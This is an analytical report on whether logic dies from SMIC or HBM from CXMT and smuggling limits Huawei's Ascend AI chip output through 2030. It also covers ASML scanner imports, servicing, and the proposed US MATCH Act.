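In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei uses up its foreign stock during 2026. John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that China would now have to make the 910C itself, and that it was far from clear it could do so at scale, or even at all. Moolenaar and McGuire were both arguing against sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and their case is stronger if Huawei is weak. McGuire points out that chip companies hoping to sell there have the opposite incentive, to present Huawei as strong.

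The Ascend 950 is the better test because it depends on SMIC far more than the 910C did. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 includes about 1.07 million 950s, which need 2.1 million good dies, or 2.7 million if a fifth of the packages fail. To make 2.7 million in a year, SMIC would have to start about 7,800 wafers a month, assuming 143 dies per wafer and a 20% yield. This is a small part of any estimate of its advanced capacity, so a large shortfall in 950s would be a bad sign for SMIC, unless memory or packaging explained it.

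The early evidence is mixed. Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) reports a September 2026 question-and-answer session with Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei. Xu said the volume of the 950PR, the version for running models, was not large so far. The training version, the 950DT, was still in testing, and he expected Huawei to supply it in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei was selling as many Ascends as it could produce.

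The 950PR probably uses ordinary memory instead of HBM, so an HBM shortage would not explain its low volume. A shortage of logic dies or packaging capacity could explain it. When asked which steps were holding production back, however, Xu did not single out SMIC, but said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's and mentioned severe shortages of memory and optical modules. Ordinary memory was also scarce, so the cause is unclear.

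### Two readings of a weaker chip

The 950 has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C, and chip designers seldom plan such a drop. McGuire infers that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced AI chips in China, and that TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. In the interview, McGuire said a switch from two dies to one could instead explain the drop, but the 950 still has two.

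Epoch AI's explanation that smaller dies yield better and are cheaper to mass-produce fits the numbers well. Total logic area fell by 40% and computing power by about 38%. The 950 is weaker because it contains less silicon, and its computing power per square millimetre is about the same as before. Huawei also used some of the area for circuits that make the chip easier to program, a benefit that is not reflected in its performance on paper.

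Both readings imply that SMIC has trouble producing 665 mm² dies at an acceptable yield. McGuire takes the smaller die as a symptom of low output, while Epoch AI takes it as a way to increase output. The design supports the shared premise but doesn't show how many 950s SMIC can make. McGuire's stronger suggestion, that SMIC made few or no 910 dies, is possible, but the specifications fall well short of establishing it.

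### Large dies on N+3

The Ascend 950 uses SMIC's N+3 process, which first appeared in a phone. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the teardown firm TechInsights, identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Three months later, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 will not be viable for data-center AI chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will cause low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor's. This forecast is based only on logic fabrication, not memory.

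Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, give some physical reasons for caution. They found that N+3 matches the density of N6, an older TSMC process, but needs far more aggressive multipatterning and is less mature and more expensive. SMIC appears to print the guides for its transistor fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that carry current, 128 nm apart and then divide that spacing by four. The fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Tall, narrow fins work better electrically, but making them too tall and narrow leaves them fragile and uneven, which lowers yield. The measurements come from finished chips, so they can't be used to work out how many others SMIC discarded.

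TechInsights' March argument already needs qualifying. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was in mass production on N+3 in the first quarter of 2026, so the process can make data-center dies of about 400 mm², nearly three times the area of the Kirin 9030. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging would allow reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability, an approach Huawei had already adopted. The March argument still applies to dies close to the maximum printable size and implies that Huawei will have to build bigger chips from more dies.

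### Competition for SMIC's wafers

Even good yields would not help Ascend much if the wafers went to other chips. McGuire notes that SMIC makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. If they were all as large as the Kirin 9030, at 140 mm², a wafer would hold about 450 of them. At a 70% yield, which Epoch AI uses as an illustration for a Kirin, the phone chips would take around 13,000 wafers a month. That is 60% of the capacity Morgan Stanley estimated for 2025, but 30% of SemiAnalysis's figure. Morgan Stanley's lower estimate would therefore leave AI chips with a smaller share of a smaller total.

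In July 2026, Liang and Li counted 15 claimants to the remaining wafers and called SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. Because they compare logic capacity with design ability, their claim does not show that logic is scarcer than memory. Moolenaar's letter cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Rationing is good evidence of a shortage. It also means that Huawei's output can rise while the total for all Chinese designers does not.

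Phones may need fewer wafers in future. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* that smartphones made up 14.3% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5% a year earlier. SMIC's Zhao Haijun expected demand from phones to keep falling. These percentages include cheap phone components from older lines, so they do not measure how many advanced wafers have become free.

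### How long the shortage could last

SMIC's results for the same quarter suggest steady but modest growth. Zhang reports that its total monthly capacity rose from 1.097 million to 1.117 million wafers in three months. SMIC counts in 200 mm equivalents, so the increase is about 9,000 300 mm wafers across all nodes. Utilization reached 97.3%, partly because SMIC slowed its engineering and development wafers to fill urgent orders. If any of those were 7 nm-class test wafers, the delay may have slowed SMIC's own learning. Pan and Baptista (2026), in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, add that some equipment now takes more than 24 months to arrive. A tool ordered at the end of 2026 with a 24-month lead time would reach the fab at the end of 2028.

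Zhao's forecast in November that supply would stay tight through 2027 concerned the whole semiconductor supply chain for AI, so it is weak evidence about 7 nm logic. According to Zhang's more useful account of the same briefing, Zhao described an industry consensus that capacity would be very short in 2027 and probably until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, AI-related memory might reach a basic balance, while computing chips or the chips that support them might still be scarce. Xu expected the whole chain to reach a balance only in about 2029 worldwide, and somewhat later in China.

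Huawei's plans could prolong a logic shortage. Epoch AI reports that Huawei intends to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and double it again with the 970 in 2028. The 960 stays on N+3, and the 970 probably moves to the slightly denser N+4. If the rest of the gain came from additional silicon, a 960 would need twice the logic area of a 950, and a 970 more than three times. SMIC would have to triple its supply of good silicon to make the same number of chips. Better circuit design would reduce that requirement, and total computing power would still grow because each chip would be more powerful. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit for now, but it warns that using more logic per gigabyte of memory could move the bottleneck to SMIC's wafer output.

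## Forecasts that memory will limit finished chips

Huawei can run short of accelerators even if SMIC makes plenty of logic dies, because most accelerators also need HBM. Several analysts expect a shortage of HBM to limit China's accelerator output until about 2028. They argue that SMIC has enough capacity for millions of Ascend dies a year, while Chinese memory makers have barely begun to produce HBM and foreign ones are no longer allowed to sell it to China.

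### The foreign stockpile

Each HBM stack holds eight or more dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. At the start of December 2024, the United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China and required compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks China had amassed, including 7 million in the weeks between the announcement and the deadline.

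A September 2025 analysis argued that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced SMIC's die production as the bottleneck. It estimated that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Outsiders cannot check that estimate against shipments, because dies made by TSMC could have supplied every chip Huawei shipped. Better evidence of a memory shortage comes from trade talks, where China's negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not to restore access to TSMC or lithography tools. Beijing apparently saw memory as the more urgent problem, although it may also have asked for what it thought it could get.

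Patel and colleagues expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips that year without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI later arrived at a much higher total, a median of 1.5 million Ascend units, by estimating each source of memory separately. The last column of the table converts these units to H100 equivalents, counting each 950 as 0.5 and each 910C as 0.8.

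| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR figure is a production target from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, not an estimate Epoch AI derived from memory supply. Epoch AI did judge that CXMT made enough LPDDR, a low-power DRAM common in phones, to support hundreds of thousands of these chips.

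The 910C figure starts from the 13 million stacks, each holding 16 GB. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory used for about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but if a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei used 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would fill 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work. Huawei also used smuggled HBM for part of its 2025 production, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

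The 280,000 figure is sensitive to both assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If either Huawei's share of the stockpile or the packaging yield were 90% instead of 80%, the leftover stacks would be enough for about 410,000 chips. If either were 70%, they would be enough for about 150,000.

The 950DT needs faster memory than the older stacks provide. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the chip's 96 GB version in 2026, with four 24 GB stacks. It estimates the supply of smuggled memory by taking unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and dividing it by $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

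The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It is five times the roughly 300,000 that Patel and colleagues expected, but the two estimates of domestic HBM are close. Two million 16 GB stacks hold 32 million GB, and 240,000 950DTs would use about 29 million GB after packaging losses. Nearly all the difference between the chip totals comes from foreign HBM and the 950PR.

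The 950PR also weakens the argument that only memory limits output. If logic dies were abundant, Huawei could make more 950PRs when HBM is short, yet Tom's Hardware expected even 750,000 to fall short of demand. Slow production at SMIC may be part of the reason. JP Morgan estimates that turning a new wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. At that pace, a 950PR finished in December 2026 would have started as a wafer in April. The HBM shortage therefore explains Huawei's mix of Ascend models in 2026 better than its total output.

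### Chinese-made HBM to 2028

Epoch AI modelled Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM alone to see what the company could sustain without foreign memory. The wafer figures come from another SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

| Year | CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year end | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | Not given |
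| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers are increasing their own production. Epoch AI also assumes that XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, supplies a tenth as much HBM, all of it to Huawei. It assumes a five-month production lag, so if CXMT's capacity grows steadily within each year, the chips finished in 2028 would use memory from about 725,000 CXMT wafers, not the 1.2 million that the year-end rate would suggest.

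Epoch AI expects just under 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028, about 1% of what it expects from Nvidia. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's figure is 2.8 million. Both figures assume that HBM remains the limit, so output would be lower if logic or packaging capacity ran out first.

CXMT has far more DRAM capacity than it uses for HBM. Wang and colleagues put its total at about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect it to reach 350,000 by the end of 2026. Ordinary DRAM is the better business because it yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and sells at higher margins. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and its share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway and include that pressure in their estimates, so the 2028 figure depends on a political decision as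 well as on engineering.

Manufacturing losses are the other constraint. Wang and colleagues assume that, for CXMT's eight-high HBM3, 35% of DRAM dies work and 70% of stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is about 25%. Taller stacks are harder to assemble. If each added die carried the same independent risk, an assembly yield of 70% at eight dies would fall to about 59% at twelve.

In a forecast for 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald similarly concluded that China probably makes large numbers of AI logic dies but lacks the HBM to turn them into accelerators. Grunewald expected China to acquire computing power equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000, and about a quarter of the total to come from domestically made Ascends. At roughly 2.5 H100s per B300, the Ascends would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 in Epoch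 AI's estimate. Grunewald expected domestic production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT made more HBM.

Estimates of China's own HBM output in 2026 have ranged from 2 million to 7 million stacks, and timing alone could explain the gap. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs would require 1.2 million stacks after allowing for packaging losses, and adding the HBM that goes to other designers brings the national total to about 1.6 million. Epoch AI's allowances for growth during the year and for production time cut Huawei's output to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so leaving them out would raise the total to about 6 million. A forecaster who counts finished chips will therefore get a figure near 2 million, while one who multiplies December's wafer rate by twelve will get something close to 7 million. The number of chips also depends on stack size. Two million stacks would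 be enough for 250,000 910Cs, or for 400,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs if each stack held 24 GB and a fifth of packages failed.

### CXMT's progress in late 2026

Early in 2026, Digital Today reported that CXMT planned to switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice the figure Epoch AI used, and mass-produce HBM3 by the end of the year. But TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that technical barriers and requirements to use domestic suppliers were delaying mass production, and that another Chinese maker, JHICC, was producing older HBM2E only on a small scale.

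The cautious view was more accurate. According to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, which is newer than HBM3, by the end of August. The company planned to expand production in 2027, and Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026).

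In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix. CXMT was due to start limited production within two months, and in tests its memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. A month later, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

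These reports suggest that the forecast of 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM in 2026 is too high. With a five-month lag, the memory for those chips had to start production by July, before the first reports of even small HBM3E batches. Huawei's Eric Xu also expected volume supply only around the turn of the year. If all 320,000 950DTs slipped into 2027, the 2026 total would fall to 1.18 million. But Huawei already ships HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer, as Downing notes, so it may have a source that outsiders have missed.

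Events have contradicted the 2028 forecast less. Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, as it now appears to be doing. They expected HBM3E, which is harder to make, to yield less than 25%, but the reported range of 20% to 30% is about what they assumed for HBM3. CXMT's technology is therefore roughly as advanced as they expected, but its production volume is lower. To reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, it would have to expand very quickly after starting late.

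### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also worked out a deliberately generous case for 2030. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year, but Epoch AI assumed 2 million, with 30% used for HBM. The resulting 600,000 HBM wafers a month would be 18 times the level at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

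This is at least 12 times the 2028 result, and memory supply explains only part of the increase. CXMT and XMC together would have HBM capacity for 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, so 600,000 is about 5.5 times as many. Allowing for the production lag, the increase in usable wafers is closer to 4.5 times.

The rest comes from an assumption about chip design. Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, has 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). If it is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, it will equal about one H100, which means 288 GB per H100-equivalent. For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with eight times the 950's speed and 384 GB of memory. That is 96 GB per H100-equivalent, so each gigabyte would support three times as much computing power as in the 960DT. Multiplying 3 by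 4.5 to 5.5 gives an increase of 14 to 17 times, within Epoch AI's range.

Huawei has not published specifications for the 980, and Epoch AI calls the chip's memory figure especially uncertain. If the 980 needed as much memory per unit of computing power as the 960DT, the 2030 range would fall to 4 million to 6 million H100-equivalents. With 1.4 million DRAM wafers instead of 2 million, the original range would fall to about 8 million to 13 million. Epoch AI considers it reasonable that CXMT could expand its HBM capacity tenfold from its level at the end of 2026, to 300,000 wafers a month. If CXMT were the only supplier, Huawei could then make 6 million to 9 million H100-equivalents.

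### Slower memory and smuggled memory

Huawei could avoid the HBM limit by building more chips like the 950PR. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates its answer piece by piece, a stage called decoding. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads, so slower memory delays it little. Decoding reads the model's parameters repeatedly. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. If each takes one byte, the 950PR's memory can deliver them at most 43 times a second, compared with 108 for the 950DT. Serving many users together lets them share some of those reads, but does not remove the 950PR's disadvantage.

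A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds about three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The 750,000 950PRs would therefore need only about 40% more DRAM wafers than the 240,000 950DTs, despite containing about four times as much memory. But ordinary DRAM is also scarce, and Wang and colleagues think the worldwide shortage could last through 2028. Epoch AI sees no sign of further chips without HBM in Huawei's roadmap to 2029, though it notes that a severe shortage could change those plans. The 950PR shows that slower memory can support a large product line, but such memory does not replace HBM for generating text or training models.

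Smuggling matters more for the chips that do need HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei told customers the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find that memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. If it is right, forecasts based on Chinese-made HBM alone will understate Huawei's output in 2027, and actual output will depend partly on how well export rules are enforced.

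The prices suggest a severe memory shortage. According to Stan, a Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than $37,000, an increase of 20% to 50% in two months. Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000 for the card. Four units of HBM at the broker's price would cost $16,000, more than two-fifths of the new card price. Buyers would have little reason to pay so much for memory if they could not get logic dies to go with it.

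Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it obtained from domestic makers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausibly large. At $4,000 for a stack of 24 to 36 GB, or $111 to $167 per gigabyte, the memory would cost around $300 billion or more.

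### When logic becomes the limit again

Every failed package wastes both working logic dies and working HBM, so packaging yield changes Huawei's output without changing which component is scarcer. If packaging yield were 50% instead of 80%, the forecast for 2028 would fall from 1 million H100-equivalents to about 625,000. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT and its partners to find packaging the HBM itself easier than making the DRAM dies, partly because export controls restrict packaging less.

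Computing power per gigabyte of memory affects which component is scarcer, but Epoch AI does not say when this would make SMIC the bottleneck again. The next table estimates how many wafers SMIC would have to start each month for Huawei's AI chips alone. The estimates assume that each die is the size of the Ascend 950's and has a quarter of an H100's computing power, and that a fifth of packages fail. For 2030, they add 20% to each die's computing power, in line with the expected density of SMIC's N+4 process.

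| Case | H100-equivalents | Wafers a month at 20% die yield | Wafers a month at 50% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | 1 million | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| 2028, same HBM, three times the computing power per gigabyte | 3 million | 44,000 | 17,000 |
| 2028, ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 160,000 | 64,000 |
| 2030, optimistic case, low end | 12 million | 146,000 | 58,000 |
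| 2030, optimistic case, high end | 18 million | 219,000 | 87,000 |

In the first case, memory is clearly the tighter limit, because even at a 20% yield Huawei would need less than a fifth of the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027. Tripling the computing power per gigabyte of memory would take more than half of that capacity at the same yield. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips would compete for the same wafers, so logic chip production could become the limit by 2027. The smuggling case would need twice SMIC's forecast capacity, so Huawei could not use most of the extra memory unless yields improved.

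The optimistic case for 2030 depends on yields in the same way. At a 20% yield, Huawei alone would need about as much wafer capacity as Goldman Sachs expects SMIC to add between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. At 50%, it would need 58,000 to 87,000 wafers a month, which is plausible if SMIC expands as fast as Goldman expects and gives Huawei a large share.

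## Whether imported lithography machines keep arriving and keep running

Every forecast of Chinese wafer capacity assumes that the immersion scanners China has imported will keep working, and most assume that more will arrive. Nearly all of these machines come from ASML, which ships about 90% of the world's immersion scanners. Dutch and American rules on selling and repairing them could therefore affect China's capacity in 2030 more than any Chinese spending plan.

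### How many wafers one scanner adds

No public source gives an exact count of China's immersion scanners. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. If purchases in 2023 fell between those levels, the four-year total is about 135 to 220. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put the whole fleet at several hundred, which is plausible once machines bought before 2021 and after 2024 are included.

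The capacity that one more scanner adds to a 7 nm line depends on its speed, its working hours and the number of times each wafer passes through it:

extra wafer starts per month = wafers per hour × 730 hours × share of time spent exposing ÷ immersion passes per wafer

Scanners in ASML's NXT:1980 series expose at least 275 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 40 immersion passes, a scanner that spends 80% of its time exposing wafers adds about 4,000 wafer starts a month. The table shows the results for other values of both assumptions.

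| Immersion passes per wafer | 60% of time exposing | 80% of time exposing | 90% of time exposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,000 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |

The number of passes matters most. The last row is close to the extreme case of a fab running every lithography step on immersion scanners. Denser processes need more passes, and going from 40 to 60 passes would cut each scanner's contribution by a third. The faster machines in the series, at 330 wafers an hour, would raise every figure by a fifth.

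The 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis credited to SMIC at the end of 2025 would need about 11 scanners if each supports 4,000 wafers a month, or about 28 if each supports 1,600. China bought at least 135 scanners in four years, so a lack of scanners is probably not what limits SMIC's 7 nm output today. Fabs could move more scanners from other lines, but they would then make fewer 28 nm chips and less memory.

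### What China can still buy

In 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for the more advanced immersion scanners, and it widened its controls in September 2024. Chinese firms therefore had about two years after the first broad US controls to stock up. Many Chinese buyers can still get older immersion models, including the NXT:1980 series.

US companies may not ship any tool, however old, to a Chinese fab that the US government lists as advanced, but Dutch and Japanese companies can sell those fabs simpler tools, though not certain advanced ones. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US firms were barred from supplying, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

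A rule based on the customer's declared product is hard to enforce, because the same scanner can print 28 nm chips in single exposures or 7 nm chips in several. McGuire lists newer SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company describes as 28 nm projects, and says evidence suggests they are working well below 28 nm. Those sites were not on the US trade blacklist when McGuire testified in November 2025. McGuire doesn't set out the evidence in the testimony, so it gives some reason to suspect these fabs but is a weaker basis for estimating their 7 nm capacity.

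Chinese firms also improve scanners after delivery. A US rule of December 2024 restricted software that could unlock settings useful for multipatterning. The American Enterprise Institute report says Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own ways to make 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment. Such work can plausibly improve a machine's alignment and speed, but it can't change the wavelength of the light, and replacing the main lens would be far harder than rewriting software. Independent upgrades therefore make more of the existing scanners usable for 7 nm, but they don't make immersion scanners a substitute for EUV.

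China's share of ASML's revenue is falling. It was more than a third in 2024 and nearly a third in 2025, and Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that the company expects about 20% in 2026. The falling share overstates the decline in shipments, because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a proposed US law would endanger up to $9 billion in sales. If that is roughly a year of ASML's sales in China, it is about a quarter less than the company sold there in 2024.

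At 2024 prices and product mix, $9 billion of sales would include about 70 immersion scanners. The number going to advanced logic is unknown, but the next table shows how much capacity a quarter of them would add, assuming 1,600 to 4,000 wafers per scanner. Its second row assumes that imports fall back to the level of 2021 and 2022.

| Immersion scanners imported a year | Scanners for advanced logic | Wafer starts a month added each year |
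|---|---|---|
| 70 | 17 or 18 | 28,000–70,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 8,000–20,000 |

Goldman Sachs's forecast that SMIC will add 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month each year fits the first row. The second row allows at most about the 20,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected to be added each year, unless fabs reassign scanners they already own. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects fab construction in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond, so a fall to 20 machines a year looks unlikely under current rules.

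### What ASML's engineers do

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and carry out preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Immersion scanners also need specialized maintenance about every six months. The excimer lasers that produce their light wear out, and these come from ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Engineers also update software, diagnose faults and help the fab adjust its process, so their work can raise yields as well as keep machines running.

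US companies stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs after Washington restricted it. Allied companies largely face no such restriction, and McGuire says they still work at SMIC and Huawei facilities.

Without this support, repairs would take longer, so each machine would spend less time exposing wafers. If a scanner that had supported 4,000 wafers a month went from exposing wafers 80% of the time to 60%, it would support 3,000. Alignment between layers, called overlay, could also drift. A fab that catches the error in time can strip off the light-sensitive film and repeat the exposure, which uses more scanner time. If the fab misses the error, the misaligned dies fail, which lowers yield rather than the number of wafers.

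As spare parts ran out, fabs would take parts from other scanners. Stripping one machine in ten would shrink the fleet by a tenth immediately but might keep the other nine running longer. A company with both old and new lines would probably strip the scanners that print 28 nm chips first, so its 7 nm output could hold steady for some time while its fleet shrank.

The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have at the end of 2026 and removes a fixed percentage of effective capacity each year from 2027 to 2030. The last column adds 20,000 wafers of new monthly capacity at the end of each year.

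| Annual loss | Share of original capacity left at end 2030 | Wafers a month with no additions | Wafers a month with 20,000 added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| 5% | 81% | 49,000 | 123,000 |
| 10% | 66% | 39,000 | 108,000 |
| 20% | 41% | 25,000 | 84,000 |

If SMIC loses 5% of its capacity a year, new capacity easily exceeds the losses. At 20% a year, SMIC would end 2030 with 40% less capacity than if its machines had kept working, but still more than it had in 2026. Capacity declines only in the column without additions. Stopping new sales would not be enough to cause that decline, because SMIC could take scanners from older lines. A 20% loss in 2027 would remove 12,000 wafers a month of capacity, which three to eight reassigned scanners could replace.

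China could reassign only so much capacity from older lines, because the scanners there would be wearing out too. If China had 135 machines at the end of 2026, the low end of the four-year estimate, a loss of 20% a year would leave the equivalent of 55 at the end of 2030. Those could print 88,000 to 220,000 wafers a month if they were used only for 7 nm production. China could therefore still be making 7 nm chips in 2030 even if its scanners wore out quickly, but it would have to choose between AI logic, memory and the older chips that its carmakers and appliance makers use. Taking scanners from CXMT would also worsen Huawei's memory shortage.

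### The MATCH Act

The most serious attempt to stop both sales and servicing is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which members of both US parties introduced in April 2026. It would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to their companies' machines. The United States would claim jurisdiction because the machines contain American technology, such as Cymer's light sources.

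The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets a deadline of 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text offered in committee, allows 240 days and an extension of up to 60, and would expire after five years. If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, US controls on allied machines would begin between about the end of May and the end of October 2027. The House text would give Chinese buyers up to three more months to stockpile before the first deadline, although ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance.

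Both versions would replace today's fab-by-fab sales rules with a near-ban on exporting "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China. The sponsors' summary, published by Capitol Releases, gives immersion scanners as an example. Fabs that foreign companies already own and operate in China would be exempt. Other fabs could no longer import an NXT:1980 by claiming to make 28 nm chips.

The rules on servicing are nearly as broad. Anyone servicing a chokepoint machine in China would need a licence, and so would anyone servicing other tools at an advanced fab if the tools contained any American technology. The Senate bill would require officials to deny those licences. The House text appears to apply a presumption of denial at advanced fabs, which would leave a little more room for exceptions. The House definition of servicing covers remote help, software updates, training and advice on a fab's process,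 so ASML could not avoid the licence requirement by replacing visits with remote support.

The supply of spare parts is disputed. ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers if ASML had to leave China. The U.S. House text directs agencies to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints, and would bar allied exports to advanced fabs of any item with American content. Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little beyond the minimum.

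In early December 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether to pass the MATCH Act. Supporters planned to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but its wording was still under negotiation, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). On 2 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) reported that a crucial vote was approaching.

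The Dutch government opposes the bill mainly because it would let Washington decide what a Dutch company may export. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China under the bill (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and has since announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

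Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that European controls were effective, with "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). His statement is consistent with McGuire's account of ASML engineers at SMIC, since leakage usually means breaking the rules and the Dutch rules largely allow servicing. The two sides disagree about what the rules should forbid.

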